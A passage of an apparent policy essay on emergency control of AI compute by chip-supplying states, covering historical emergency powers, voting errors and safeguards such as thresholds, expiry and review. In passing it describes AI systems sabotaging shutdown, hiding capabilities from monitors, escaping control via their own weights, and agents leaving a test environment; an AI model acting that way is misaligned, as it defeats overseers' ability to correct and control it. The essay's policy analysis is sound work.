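Defenders of compute control can also apply the unilateralist's curse to AI companies. If five companies could each launch a dangerous system, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one launched it. This is a good argument against letting each company decide alone. But it supports shared decisions about launches for the same reason that the table supports shared decisions about shutdowns, so it doesn't support letting a supplier state decide alone.

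Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone should give weight to the judgement of others in the same position, for example by putting the decision to a vote.

### When every state reads the same report

The figures in the table assume that the five states make their mistakes independently, but allies often share intelligence. If all five rely on one report, they are all right or all wrong. Every voting rule, even unanimity, then gives the same result as one state deciding alone, with 10% false alarms and 20% of emergencies missed.

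If the five rely on a shared report half the time and judge independently the other half, the majority rule has a false alarm rate of 5.4%, about six times the rate in the table, and misses about 13% of emergencies. Observers who see four allies agree cannot tell from the votes whether the allies judged independently or relied on the same report, so they don't know how much evidence the agreement provides.

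Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his reports to the Americans, who presented the claim to the Security Council. Curveball later admitted that he had made it up.

Governments may depend on even fewer sources for evidence about AI. Developers usually know first what their systems can do, and they can decide how much outsiders see. OpenAI set the dates that outside investigators of the July break-in could examine, so five governments relying on the investigators' findings would all be missing the same information. According to Common Dreams, Sanders spoke after Anthropic announced that it was halting its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them. That is a serious warning, but five governments that repeated it would all be relying on one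 source.

Sharing information can also improve each state's judgement, so banning it would be a mistake. States gain most when they share raw evidence and reach conclusions separately. For example, two laboratories in different countries could each test a copy of the same stolen model before learning the other's result.

States that vote on whether an emergency exists need differing interests as well as independent evidence. The supplier states share an interest in keeping their lead, so their errors would probably lean the same way even if they shared no intelligence. Affected states lose from a false alarm and have a reason to look for weaknesses in the evidence, so their agreement that an emergency exists is more informative. But a state that wants chips also has a reason to play down the danger, so a body made up only of affected states would probably miss too many emergencies.

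## What emergency powers have done in the past

The fifth premise of the emergency argument is that the world can trust the supplier states to use control of AI compute only to avert a catastrophe. Governments have taken emergency powers hundreds of times, so their record is some of the best evidence on that premise. Critics expect rulers to abuse such powers, and they expect a ratchet, meaning that some or all of the powers tend to outlast the emergency.

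### Germany, India and Egypt

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take the measures necessary to restore public order, and suspend seven basic rights while doing so. The parliament, called the Reichstag, could cancel any of these measures. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than 130 times, partly against armed uprisings, and the republic survived. But in July 1930, when the Reichstag cancelled a budget decree, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new decree. In 1932 Hindenburg issued 66 emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws.

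On 27 February 1933 fire destroyed much of the Reichstag building. The next day President Hindenburg signed a decree, drafted in Adolf Hitler's cabinet, with the stated purpose of defending the state against Communist violence. It suspended, until further notice, all seven of the rights that the constitution let the president suspend in an emergency, so the police could hold people without charge, close newspapers and tap telephones. A court later acquitted a Communist leader and three Bulgarian Communists of setting the fire, and convicted only a Dutch labourer. The decree stayed in force until Germany's defeat in 1945.

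In India, the president declared an emergency on 25 June 1975 at the request of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, on the ground that "internal disturbance" threatened the country's security. The opposition was organising large protests, but a court had also voided Gandhi's election thirteen days earlier. Her cabinet learned of the declaration only the next morning. The government imprisoned about 110,000 people without trial, censored the press and postponed a general election. Officials carried out more than eight million sterilisations in one year, many of them coerced. After 21 months Gandhi held the election and lost it, and the emergency ended on 21 March 1977.

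India's next parliament amended the constitution so that only war, external aggression or armed rebellion could justify a national emergency. No government has declared one since. But the Israel Democracy Institute argues that the current prime minister, Narendra Modi, has in effect ruled by decree through a long series of presidential orders, without declaring an emergency. The amendment may therefore have blocked only one of several ways to gain the same power.

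After Islamist soldiers killed President Anwar Sadat on 6 October 1981, Egypt's acting president declared a state of emergency for one year. Under a 1958 law, the police could then detain people without charge, special courts could try them, and the government could ban gatherings and censor newspapers. Parliament, where President Hosni Mubarak's party had a large majority, kept renewing the emergency. In 2010 the government promised to use the law only against terrorism and drug trafficking. Mubarak fell in 2011, and the emergency lapsed on 31 May 2012, after more than thirty years. Later presidents declared new emergencies in 2013 and 2017.

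All three governments could point to a real danger, and in each country the people who declared the emergency gained power from it. Gandhi gave up her powers after losing a vote, but the German and Egyptian emergencies continued after voters had lost the chance to end them. People remember these cases because they went so badly, so to find out how often emergencies go badly, we need to count the others too.

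### What the statistics can separate

Governments often declare emergencies. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, count at least 137 countries that declared one between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments that did so in the spring of 2020 alone.

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), gave 59% for the same number of countries and the same years, so the figure seems to depend quite a lot on the details of the analysis. Both figures are relative increases. If 4 in 100 democracies eroded in an ordinary year, 75% more would mean 7 in 100 under a state of emergency.

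The harder problem is that governments tend to declare emergencies during crises, and crises can damage democracies on their own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a severe crisis raises a democracy's yearly risk of erosion from 3% to 12%, and that declaring an emergency has no effect on that risk. Suppose also that in 1,000 years of democratic government, 100 of them in crisis, governments declare emergencies in 40 of the crisis years and 60 of the calm ones. Democracy would then erode in 6.6% of the emergency years and 3.6% of the others. Comparing those rates would suggest that emergencies raise the risk by 83%, even though they have no effect in this example.

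Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments were more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers emergency powers as one way terrorism might weaken democracy, but tentatively rates two others as likelier, the growth of a repressive state apparatus and the rise of populist politics. When researchers estimate the effects of emergencies, they can adjust for crises that they can measure. It is much harder to adjust for a leader who already plans to weaken the courts and wants an emergency as cover, though the emergency may still do harm by giving him the means. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever because they think it may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it sicker.

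Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that repression generally rose substantially after a government declared an emergency. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further terrorist attacks. The emergencies may have failed to prevent attacks or even provoked them, but governments may also have declared emergencies because they expected more attacks.

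Natural disasters give a cleaner comparison, because no government can cause an earthquake to gain power. The finding about disaster deaths that Cremer and Kemp rely on comes from research on such disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this result, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. Studying disasters largely removes the worry that the danger itself was political, but a country that lets its president declare an emergency easily may still differ from others in many ways.

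In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations and classified 115 of them, or about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the constitution more often than democracies, and emergencies over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those over natural disasters. Surprisingly, emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. One possible reason is that a stricter constitution gives a government more rules to break. If so, the share of unlawful emergencies is a poor measure of harm. In Egypt, for example, parliament's repeated approval of renewals did not make the detentions any milder.

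The COVID-19 pandemic makes governments' use of emergency powers easier to compare, because most of them faced the same virus within a few months. *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* (Edgell, Grahn and colleagues, 2020), a briefing from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, found that by June 2020 most democracies had responded with no violations of democratic standards or only minor ones. The areas of most concern were media freedom, limits on legislatures, and abusive or discriminatory enforcement. A year later, *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021), which covered 144 countries, found that violations had tended to come early and had declined over time, though they stayed high in the Middle East, North Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

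That decline counts against a simple ratchet. But V-Dem's pandemic data stop in June 2021, when many emergencies were still in force, so they don't show which powers governments kept after the danger had passed.

V-Dem researchers Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues (2020) also asked whether the violations had saved lives. In *Worth the Sacrifice?*, they found no relationship between violations and COVID-19 death rates, and concluded that better health outcomes cannot justify the violations. The data came from the first months of the pandemic, and governments that censor the press probably also undercount their dead, which would hide a difference in either direction. But a government that claims to need such measures should be able to show some benefit, and the study found none in death rates.

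Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies during the pandemic, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was better. The larger set of 853 declarations shows the opposite pattern. Supplier states are mostly well-established democracies, so their good record in ordinary times is less reassuring about how they would act when hurried and afraid.

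### Emergencies that ended

Many emergencies end, and most people forget them. After Hurricane Katrina in September 2005, President George W. Bush suspended wage rules for federal building contracts in the damaged area and restored them eight weeks later. Other American emergencies have also ended, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). The emergencies behind sanctions on South Africa, Liberia and Burundi lasted between six and eleven years. A resolution of Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, after three years. The 2009 swine flu emergency seems to have lapsed because nobody ended or renewed it.

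Some emergency measures outlast the emergency. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for the war and kept them until 1952, when a new government abolished them. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and ended it in November 2017, when a new statute put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. For example, officials could still confine a suspect to a particular town without a judge's prior approval.

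Weimar, India and Egypt therefore make emergency powers look worse than they usually are. Emergency powers usually leave some lasting change in the law without producing a dictatorship. But a few disastrous cases may account for most of the harm. The decree of February 1933 helped to establish a regime that murdered millions.

Memory is also biased in the other direction, because people stop thinking of a temporary power as an emergency power when it becomes ordinary law without a scandal. Emergency powers may therefore become permanent more often, and with less drama, than the famous abuses suggest.

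### The Security Council as lawmaker

The governments in these studies mostly ruled their own citizens. Control of AI compute by a few states would affect people in other countries, so emergency powers used across borders are a closer comparison.

Until 2001, most UN Security Council orders, such as embargoes, dealt with a particular conflict. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council adopted resolution 1373, which ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. It named no country and had no end date. Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, and to control exports of related materials.

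The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen treats these resolutions as emergency powers in *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019). In a review of the book, Vabulas (2020) explains that the Council had become a "global legislator", ruling by decree when the tradition had been to seek the consent of equal states.

Defenders of the Security Council can point out that members accepted its orders by treaty, that dozens of states spoke in an open debate before it adopted resolution 1540, and that each state writes its own laws to comply with that resolution. A similar resolution on AI chips would bind the United States as well as Indonesia, but any permanent member could veto it.

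The Council's new powers have lasted. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 are both still in force. The committee that monitors resolution 1540 began with a mandate of only two years, but the Council has renewed it repeatedly, most recently for ten years.

By contrast, European courts limited enforcement of the Council's terrorist lists. Every state had to freeze the assets of people whom a committee of Council members had linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. In October 2001 the committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. Kadi could not see the evidence against him and had no court to appeal to at the United Nations. He sued in Europe, and in 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the Union's measure because it breached his rights to defend himself and to have a judge review his case. The Union gave him a short summary of the reasons and listed him again,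 but its courts annulled that decision too. The Council's committee took him off its list in October 2012, after eleven years, and he finally won in court in July 2013.

During the case, the Council made its procedure fairer. In 2009 it created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Since 2011, if she recommends removing a person, the name comes off the list unless the whole committee objects or the Council decides to keep it.

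The Court of Justice had no authority over the Security Council, but it had leverage because the Council needed European governments to freeze assets in Europe. Most affected states lack such leverage over chips, because the United States can refuse an export licence without anyone's help. But the United States needs the Netherlands to restrict exports of lithography machines, so a Dutch or European court could perhaps do for a foreign chip maker what the Court of Justice did for Kadi.

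### The WHO and the conditions for a rollback

When SARS, a lung disease, spread from southern China in early 2003, the WHO's rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the WHO depended on governments to report cases. It went beyond those rules by using information from other sources, openly criticising China for withholding data, and advising travellers to avoid places including Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto. No treaty expressly gave it the power to issue such warnings. Canada protested, and the WHO withdrew the advice on Toronto after about a week. In July it announced that the outbreak was contained, after roughly 8,000 cases and nearly 800 deaths.

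In 2005 the WHO's member states adopted new regulations that made many of these powers permanent, including its use of unofficial reports. Kreuder-Sonnen, in E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, contrasts this with the aftermath of swine flu, which the WHO declared a pandemic. The disease turned out to be mild, and the backlash led to several restrictions on the WHO's authority.

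Kreuder-Sonnen argues that international organisations' emergency powers tend to become normal over time, according to the University of Jena's *Research Projects*. On this account, the end of the danger isn't enough to reverse them, and a rollback happens only if critics succeed in portraying the powers as disproportionate.

The WHO cases fit this explanation. The SARS outbreak ended within months, so it was hard to call the WHO's measures excessive. The later flu declaration was easier to criticize because the flu was mild and some of the WHO's advisers reportedly had ties to drug companies. Kadi's case also fits, because freezing someone's assets for eleven years on evidence he could not see looks disproportionate to almost anyone. But these are only a few cases, and because we already know that the powers shrank, we may conclude too easily that the critics had argued well. A real test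 would measure the critics' success first and then check whether a rollback followed.

*International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) describes the Security Council, the WHO and the European Union all bending the limits of their powers in a crisis. *Securitization and emergency governance in global health* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen) adds that one emergency makes it easier to treat the next problem as an emergency.

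If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, a chip regime would very likely become normal. If ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, supporters will say the controls worked, and critics won't be able to prove otherwise. If there is a near miss, supporters will say the controls need to be stronger. The hospitals, universities and companies that went without chips are best placed to show that the measures are excessive, but they would have to show what they could have done with chips they never had.

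But a power that becomes normal isn't necessarily an abuse. After SARS, the WHO's members negotiated the permanent rules, which now specify whom the Director-General must consult before declaring an emergency. A defender of compute control could hope that unilateral action would likewise lead to a treaty. However, the WHO's members had a reason to negotiate because the organisation could do little without them. A state that can control chips alone is under much less pressure to share the power.

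### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was also a preventive measure across borders. The United States, Britain and their allies claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. American officials made a last-chance argument, saying that if they waited for proof, it might come as a nuclear explosion, when it would be too late to act. UN inspectors were working in Iraq at the time and had found no stockpiles of these weapons. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months.

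After the invasion of Iraq, an American-led team searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The governments that had wrongly claimed otherwise faced no legal penalty. More than 100,000 civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion.

A few more months of inspections would have corrected the mistake about Iraq's weapons at very little risk. Even if Iraq had been rebuilding them, nobody had shown that the last chance to stop it would pass in spring 2003. Similarly, a supplier state that suspects a foreign data centre of training a dangerous model should first ask whether inspectors could find out before the training is complete.

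Intelligence agencies also underestimate threats. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's secret nuclear programme had been much more advanced than most Western analysts had believed. That discovery probably made officials in 2003 more willing to believe the worst about Iraq. So the 2003 case does not show that claims used to justify preventive action are usually false.

Two months after the invasion of Iraq, President Bush declared a national emergency to protect the country's oil revenues from legal claims. A 2014 order ended those protections but left the emergency in place. The Brennan Center records that the president continued it again in May 2026.

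### American export controls under emergency orders

The chip rules are part of a system of export controls that the United States ran under declared emergencies for long periods. The Export Administration Act of 1979 was the main statute on exports of civilian goods with military uses, and Congress let it expire several times. Each time, the president declared a national emergency and kept the existing rules in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during an emergency. The dates below come from the Brennan Center's list.

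| Emergency declared | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 1983 | 20 December 1983 | 2 months |
| 30 March 1984 | 12 July 1985 | 15 months |
| 30 September 1990 | 30 September 1993 | 3 years |
| 30 June 1994 (replaced by a new order on 19 August) | 4 April 2001 | 6 years and 9 months |
| 17 August 2001 | Still in force | Over 25 years |

Each emergency lasted longer than the one before. An emergency order was in force for about 28 of the 35 years between October 1983 and August 2018, when Congress passed a permanent statute.

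The official danger was also odd, because it was a gap in American law that arose on a date Congress had chosen. Foreign armies might certainly have bought sensitive goods if the controls had disappeared. But when Bush closed the 1994 emergency, his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Final Report on the National Emergency* described the threat as caused by the lapse of the Export Administration Act. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) states that the order of August 2001 likewise declared an "unusual and extraordinary threat" related to the Act's expiration.

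In September 2001 the Senate tried to close the gap by passing a replacement law, 85 votes to 14 (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, 2003, *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization*). The House never voted on its version, and the emergency continued for almost 17 years, until the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The emergency order probably contributed to the delay, because it kept the old rules in force, so members of Congress did not have to fear the consequences of doing nothing.

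The 2018 statute has no expiry date, unlike the one it replaced, and the 2001 emergency has not ended. Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2021) quotes the president's reason for continuing it, that a few older sanctions provisions still operate under IEEPA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026) records another renewal in August 2026.

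Companies could still export, Congress knew what was happening, and most of its members supported the controls, so this was very different from Weimar. But the result was a temporary measure that ran for years without a proper debate about its scope, which is probably the more realistic danger for compute controls.

Export controls are also not unusual in American emergencies. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, trace emergency economic powers back to a 1917 law on trade with wartime enemies. Congress extended the law to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s, and presidents used it during the Cold War for sanctions, investment limits and a tariff on all imports. In the 1970s Congress discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years and passed the National Emergencies Act and the International Emergency Economic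 Powers Act to limit such powers.

The limits did not work very well. By January 2024 presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 of them were still in force. They often last nearly a decade, and the oldest, over Iran, dates from 1979. Congress did not try to end any of them until 2023. Casey and colleagues report that some experts regard the yearly renewals as a formality. Some scholars see unchecked presidential power in this record, while others think presidents use IEEPA to quickly carry out what Congress wants, and Congress has often directed them to use it.

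Courts can still roll back such powers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not allow a president to impose tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* reports. President Trump had used it to impose them after declaring America's trade deficits an emergency. He ended the tariffs that month but renewed the emergency in March. American importers could challenge those tariffs in court, but foreigners get much less help from the courts. In a 2020 case that Casey and colleagues describe, a federal court held that a foreign man could not invoke the constitution's guarantee of due process against American sanctions because he had no connection with the United States, though he could still ask for a limited review of the decision.

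### The 2023 order on Chinese chips and AI

In the most recent example, President Joe Biden declared a national emergency on 9 August 2023 over the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies. His order named only China, with Hong Kong and Macau. The Treasury then restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. The order applies to American investors, so it controls foreigners less directly than a chip licence does. But it has the same main purpose as the chip controls, which is to slow China's progress in technologies with military uses.

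President Trump extended the emergency for another year in a notice of 3 August 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026). The notice describes the threat as "comprehensive, long-term strategies" of the countries of concern. A long-term strategy is a good reason for a law, but it has no expected end, as emergencies usually do.

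Congress has now passed such a law, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which the president signed on 18 December 2025. The Act gives the investment programme its own statutory basis but did not immediately change its rules, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write new rules, and the existing ones apply until then. The Act leaves the executive considerable freedom in writing the new rules, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*.

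This outcome is better for American voters than the long lapse after 2001. Their representatives replaced an emergency measure with a considered law in a little over two years, rather than seventeen, and can change that law. People abroad affected by the restriction had no say in the order or in the statute that made the policy permanent.

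## Conditions that could limit emergency control

Presidents could renew the export-control emergency that the United States declared in 2001 every year because no rule made renewal difficult. A supplier state that claims emergency power over AI compute could accept stricter limits in advance, and most governments have already accepted some such limits in human rights law.

### What human rights law requires in an emergency

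The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a 1966 United Nations treaty with more than 170 parties, including the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea. China has signed it but not ratified it. Article 4 allows a government to suspend some of the rights in the Covenant during an officially proclaimed public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The government may not break its other obligations under international law or discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and it may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery. It must immediately tell the other parties which rights it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends.

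In 1984 a group of 31 legal experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, and wrote a guide to these rules, the Siracusa Principles. The principles do not bind governments, but they spell out what Article 4 leaves vague.

- The danger must affect the whole population, and economic difficulties alone do not count.
- Each measure must answer an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and fear of a potential danger is not enough.
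- The government's own judgement that it needed a measure is not conclusive.
- The legislature must review the measures promptly and at regular intervals, and the ordinary courts must stay open.
- Afterwards the government must restore all rights in full and compensate people who suffered injustice.

Under the second standard, a government could shut down a data centre that holds a stolen and dangerous model, but it could not run a licensing regime solely as a precaution.

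Article 4 does not directly protect a Brazilian hospital that cannot get chips. The Covenant contains no right to buy them, and the United States has long denied that it owes Covenant duties to people outside its territory. The drafters of Article 4 were mainly thinking of a government and its own people, who can often use courts and elections to challenge it. People in affected states cannot rely on US courts or elections, so they need a longer list of protections. Each condition in the table addresses a way emergency control can fail.

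| Failure | Condition |
|---|---|
| A government calls a long-term worry an emergency | A threshold for the danger |
| The state that gains the power decides that it needs it | A separate declarer |
| The measure does more harm than the danger justifies | Proportionality |
| A state uses safety rules to protect its own firms' lead | Equal treatment of those firms |
| Reviewers can criticise a measure but not stop it | Review by someone able to end it |
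| The state that acts leaves others to pay for the damage | Compensation |
| The power outlasts the danger | Expiry |
| People without a vote at the start never get one | A dated route to representation |

### A threshold for the danger and a separate declarer

A threshold is a written description of the evidence a government must have before it uses an emergency power. Outsiders should be able to check whether the evidence exists.

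The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains a detailed example. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. Under his text of 13 July, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after determining that one of the following had occurred:

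- the system sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something that its developer or operator did not intend, and so killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- it escaped control, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

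A government could not use the power on speculation, because one of these events must already have happened. But if thieves steal a model that can help design a pathogen, the first qualifying event might be a pandemic. The bill also excludes events during structured testing. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in a test of hacking skills, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not count, although the agents had left the test environment.

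Other thresholds depend on what a system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders' Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A government could then act before any harm occurs, but only if testers can recognise such a system. For AI compute, a sensible threshold would require evidence about both capability and time. Laboratories in two countries would each have to find a particular model dangerous, and investigators would have to show that copies of it could leave a known data centre before the host government could stop them.

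If one body declares an emergency and another acts on it, the declaring body gains no power by deciding that the evidence meets the threshold. The Kill Switch Act does not separate the two roles. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can block an order, and all three work for the president. For AI compute, a panel of scientists from supplier and affected states could declare emergencies. In urgent cases the supplier state could switch off a data centre first, but the shutdown would end after three days unless the panel confirmed the emergency. That would work only for acts that engineers can undo, so the panel would have to agree before the state permanently disabled any chips.

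### Proportionality and equal treatment

Proportionality has three parts, and a measure has to pass all of them.

Emergency control must first be suitable, meaning that it can reduce the danger. Refusing to sell new chips to Malaysia would not stop a stolen model that already runs on chips there.

The measure must also be the least intrusive one that would work. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider graduated responses, in which a company could slow the system down, disable one capability, move users to a backup or an earlier version, suspend the system, or shut it down. They would also have to consider whether a response might disrupt critical infrastructure. The same approach could apply to a data centre, where engineers might isolate a few machines or cut the links between chips before shutting down the whole site.

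Finally, the measure must prevent more harm than it causes, and a government should check this for each further day, not just for the measure as a whole. Suppose that a shutdown prevents 1,000 expected deaths in its first ten days but causes two hospital patients to die each day. By the end of the tenth day, engineers have deleted nearly all copies of the stolen model, and each further day prevents only one expected death. The first ten days were clearly justified, but from the eleventh day the shutdown causes more deaths than it prevents. If officials compared only the total deaths prevented and caused since the start, they could defend the shutdown for 990 days.

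Equal treatment means that a supplier state accepts at home the limits it imposes abroad. If the United States blocks a training run in Brazil as too dangerous, it must also block such a run in California. Its officials then answer to voters who bear the same burdens, and other states have less reason to suspect that a safety rule is meant to gain a trade advantage.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March as S. 4214, partly meets this condition. It would freeze the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. It would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres or other large-scale AI uses to any country without laws comparable to those listed in the bill. The listed laws would require government approval of AI products before release, but also union jobs at data centres and a guarantee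 that data centres do not raise electricity bills. A country could therefore lose access to these chips over a labour rule unrelated to a catastrophe. The export ban would start immediately, before Congress had passed those laws for the United States. American companies could keep using their existing data centres, which hold a much larger share of the world's compute than Brazil's or Indonesia's do.

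The Kill Switch Act does better on this point, since it would apply directly to the leading American developers. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine would be about fifteen times the daily AI revenue of a company that earned $500 million a year from these systems. For one that earned $50 billion, it would be about 15% of daily AI revenue, and the company might choose to pay rather than comply.

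Affected states would also need a way to check that the United States was keeping to its own limits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none were removed. If the United States demanded inspections in Indonesia, it could open data centres in Virginia to Indonesian inspectors on the same terms.

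### Review that can end a measure, and compensation

A reviewer must be able to see the evidence and end the measure. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would report each order to Congress, but Congress could end the order only by passing a new law. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

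Of these, only the court is both independent and able to overturn the order, and only the company has a right to appeal to it. A hospital in Jakarta that used the system would get only a notice, if that was practicable. For control of AI compute, the right of appeal should extend to foreign governments and customers. Measures should expire unless officials renew them, so that a busy or unwilling official cannot prolong one by doing nothing.

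The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposes that opposition parties hold the majority on the committees that oversee emergency powers, since they have the most reason to look for abuses. The international equivalent would be a review body on which the affected states hold a majority.

Compensating a data centre's owner for a shutdown would discourage false alarms, as in Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, and would spare the owner from paying alone for everyone's protection. The supplier states could pay in advance into a fund that covers every shutdown, and the state that declared the emergency would repay the cost of any false alarm.

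The payment should cover customers' losses as well as the owner's. Suppose a data centre rents out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Thirty days of lost rent comes to $14.4 million, which would hardly deter the United States. The hospitals, banks and tax offices that depend on those chips could lose far more.

### Expiry by date and expiry by event

An expiry clause ends a power on a set date or when a stated event occurs, unless someone renews it. Everyone can check whether a date has passed, but the danger may still be there then. An event can follow the danger more closely, but someone has to decide whether it has happened, and that person may want the answer to be no.

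S. 5493 would pause the development of the most advanced AI systems. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written safety rules. The president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or hasten its end by issuing weak rules within weeks. Few government departments are ever fully staffed, so on a literal reading the pause might never end. Meeting these conditions would not show that advanced AI had become safe. The bill would also make it American policy to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, so foreign companies could be affected by a pause whose end they could not influence.

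The freeze on data centres in S. 4214 would end only after Congress had passed all the laws on the bill's list, and only if one of them expressly ended it. This condition hardly limits the freeze, because any later Congress could repeal the freeze without passing those laws. The export ban has no end date either. Each affected country could at least end the ban on exports to itself by changing its own laws. But Congress would have written the list of laws required, and the bill does not define "comparable", the standard those laws would have to meet.

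Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until people have developed proper safeguards, which they say could take decades. S. 4214 quotes a similar call for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". This seems a sensible aim for a treaty that states have accepted, but if a few states impose control until these conditions are met, it is unclear which public has to agree.

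The safest design for imposed control ends it when a set condition is met or a fixed period runs out, whichever comes first. For example, a shutdown could end when inspectors confirm that engineers have deleted the stolen model, or after fourteen days unless the states renew it.

When a group of states imposes a measure, an end date also means that those who want to continue it, rather than those who want to end it, must win a new vote. In August 1990 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Iraq with no end date. Lifting it required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto, and it lasted until May 2003. In May 2000 the Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which lapsed the following year because its supporters did not get a new resolution to extend it.

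### Ackerman's supermajoritarian escalator

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Ackerman proposes an expiry rule that becomes stricter over time, which he calls a "supermajoritarian escalator". The government may act alone for a week or two at most. A majority of the legislature can then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, each extension lasts two months. The first requires 60% of the votes, the second 70%, and all later ones 80%.

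A governing party can often win a simple majority alone, but an 80% majority usually requires the opposition's support. Ackerman expects the opposition to give that support if the danger is real and continuing, but not if it is a pretext. After roughly six months, a minority of just over a fifth can end the emergency.

South Africa's constitution contains a shorter version. A declaration lasts 21 days, a majority can extend it once by up to three months, and every later extension needs 60%. But the government never declared an emergency under this clause during the COVID-19 pandemic. For about two years it instead used an ordinary disaster law, which a minister could extend month by month without a vote. Strict limits on emergency powers may just lead governments to use laws with weaker limits.

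For AI compute, the effect of the escalator depends on who votes. If only the four main supplier states vote, three of them are enough to pass the first three votes, and the affected states have no say. Now suppose 20 states vote, the four suppliers and 16 affected states, and the suppliers always vote to continue. The last column assumes that the danger is still real and that each affected state has an independent 80% chance of recognising this.

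| Vote required | Votes of 20 | Affected states needed | Chance of ending control too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 11 | 7 of 16 | 0.02% |
| 60% | 12 | 8 of 16 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 14 | 10 of 16 | 2.7% |
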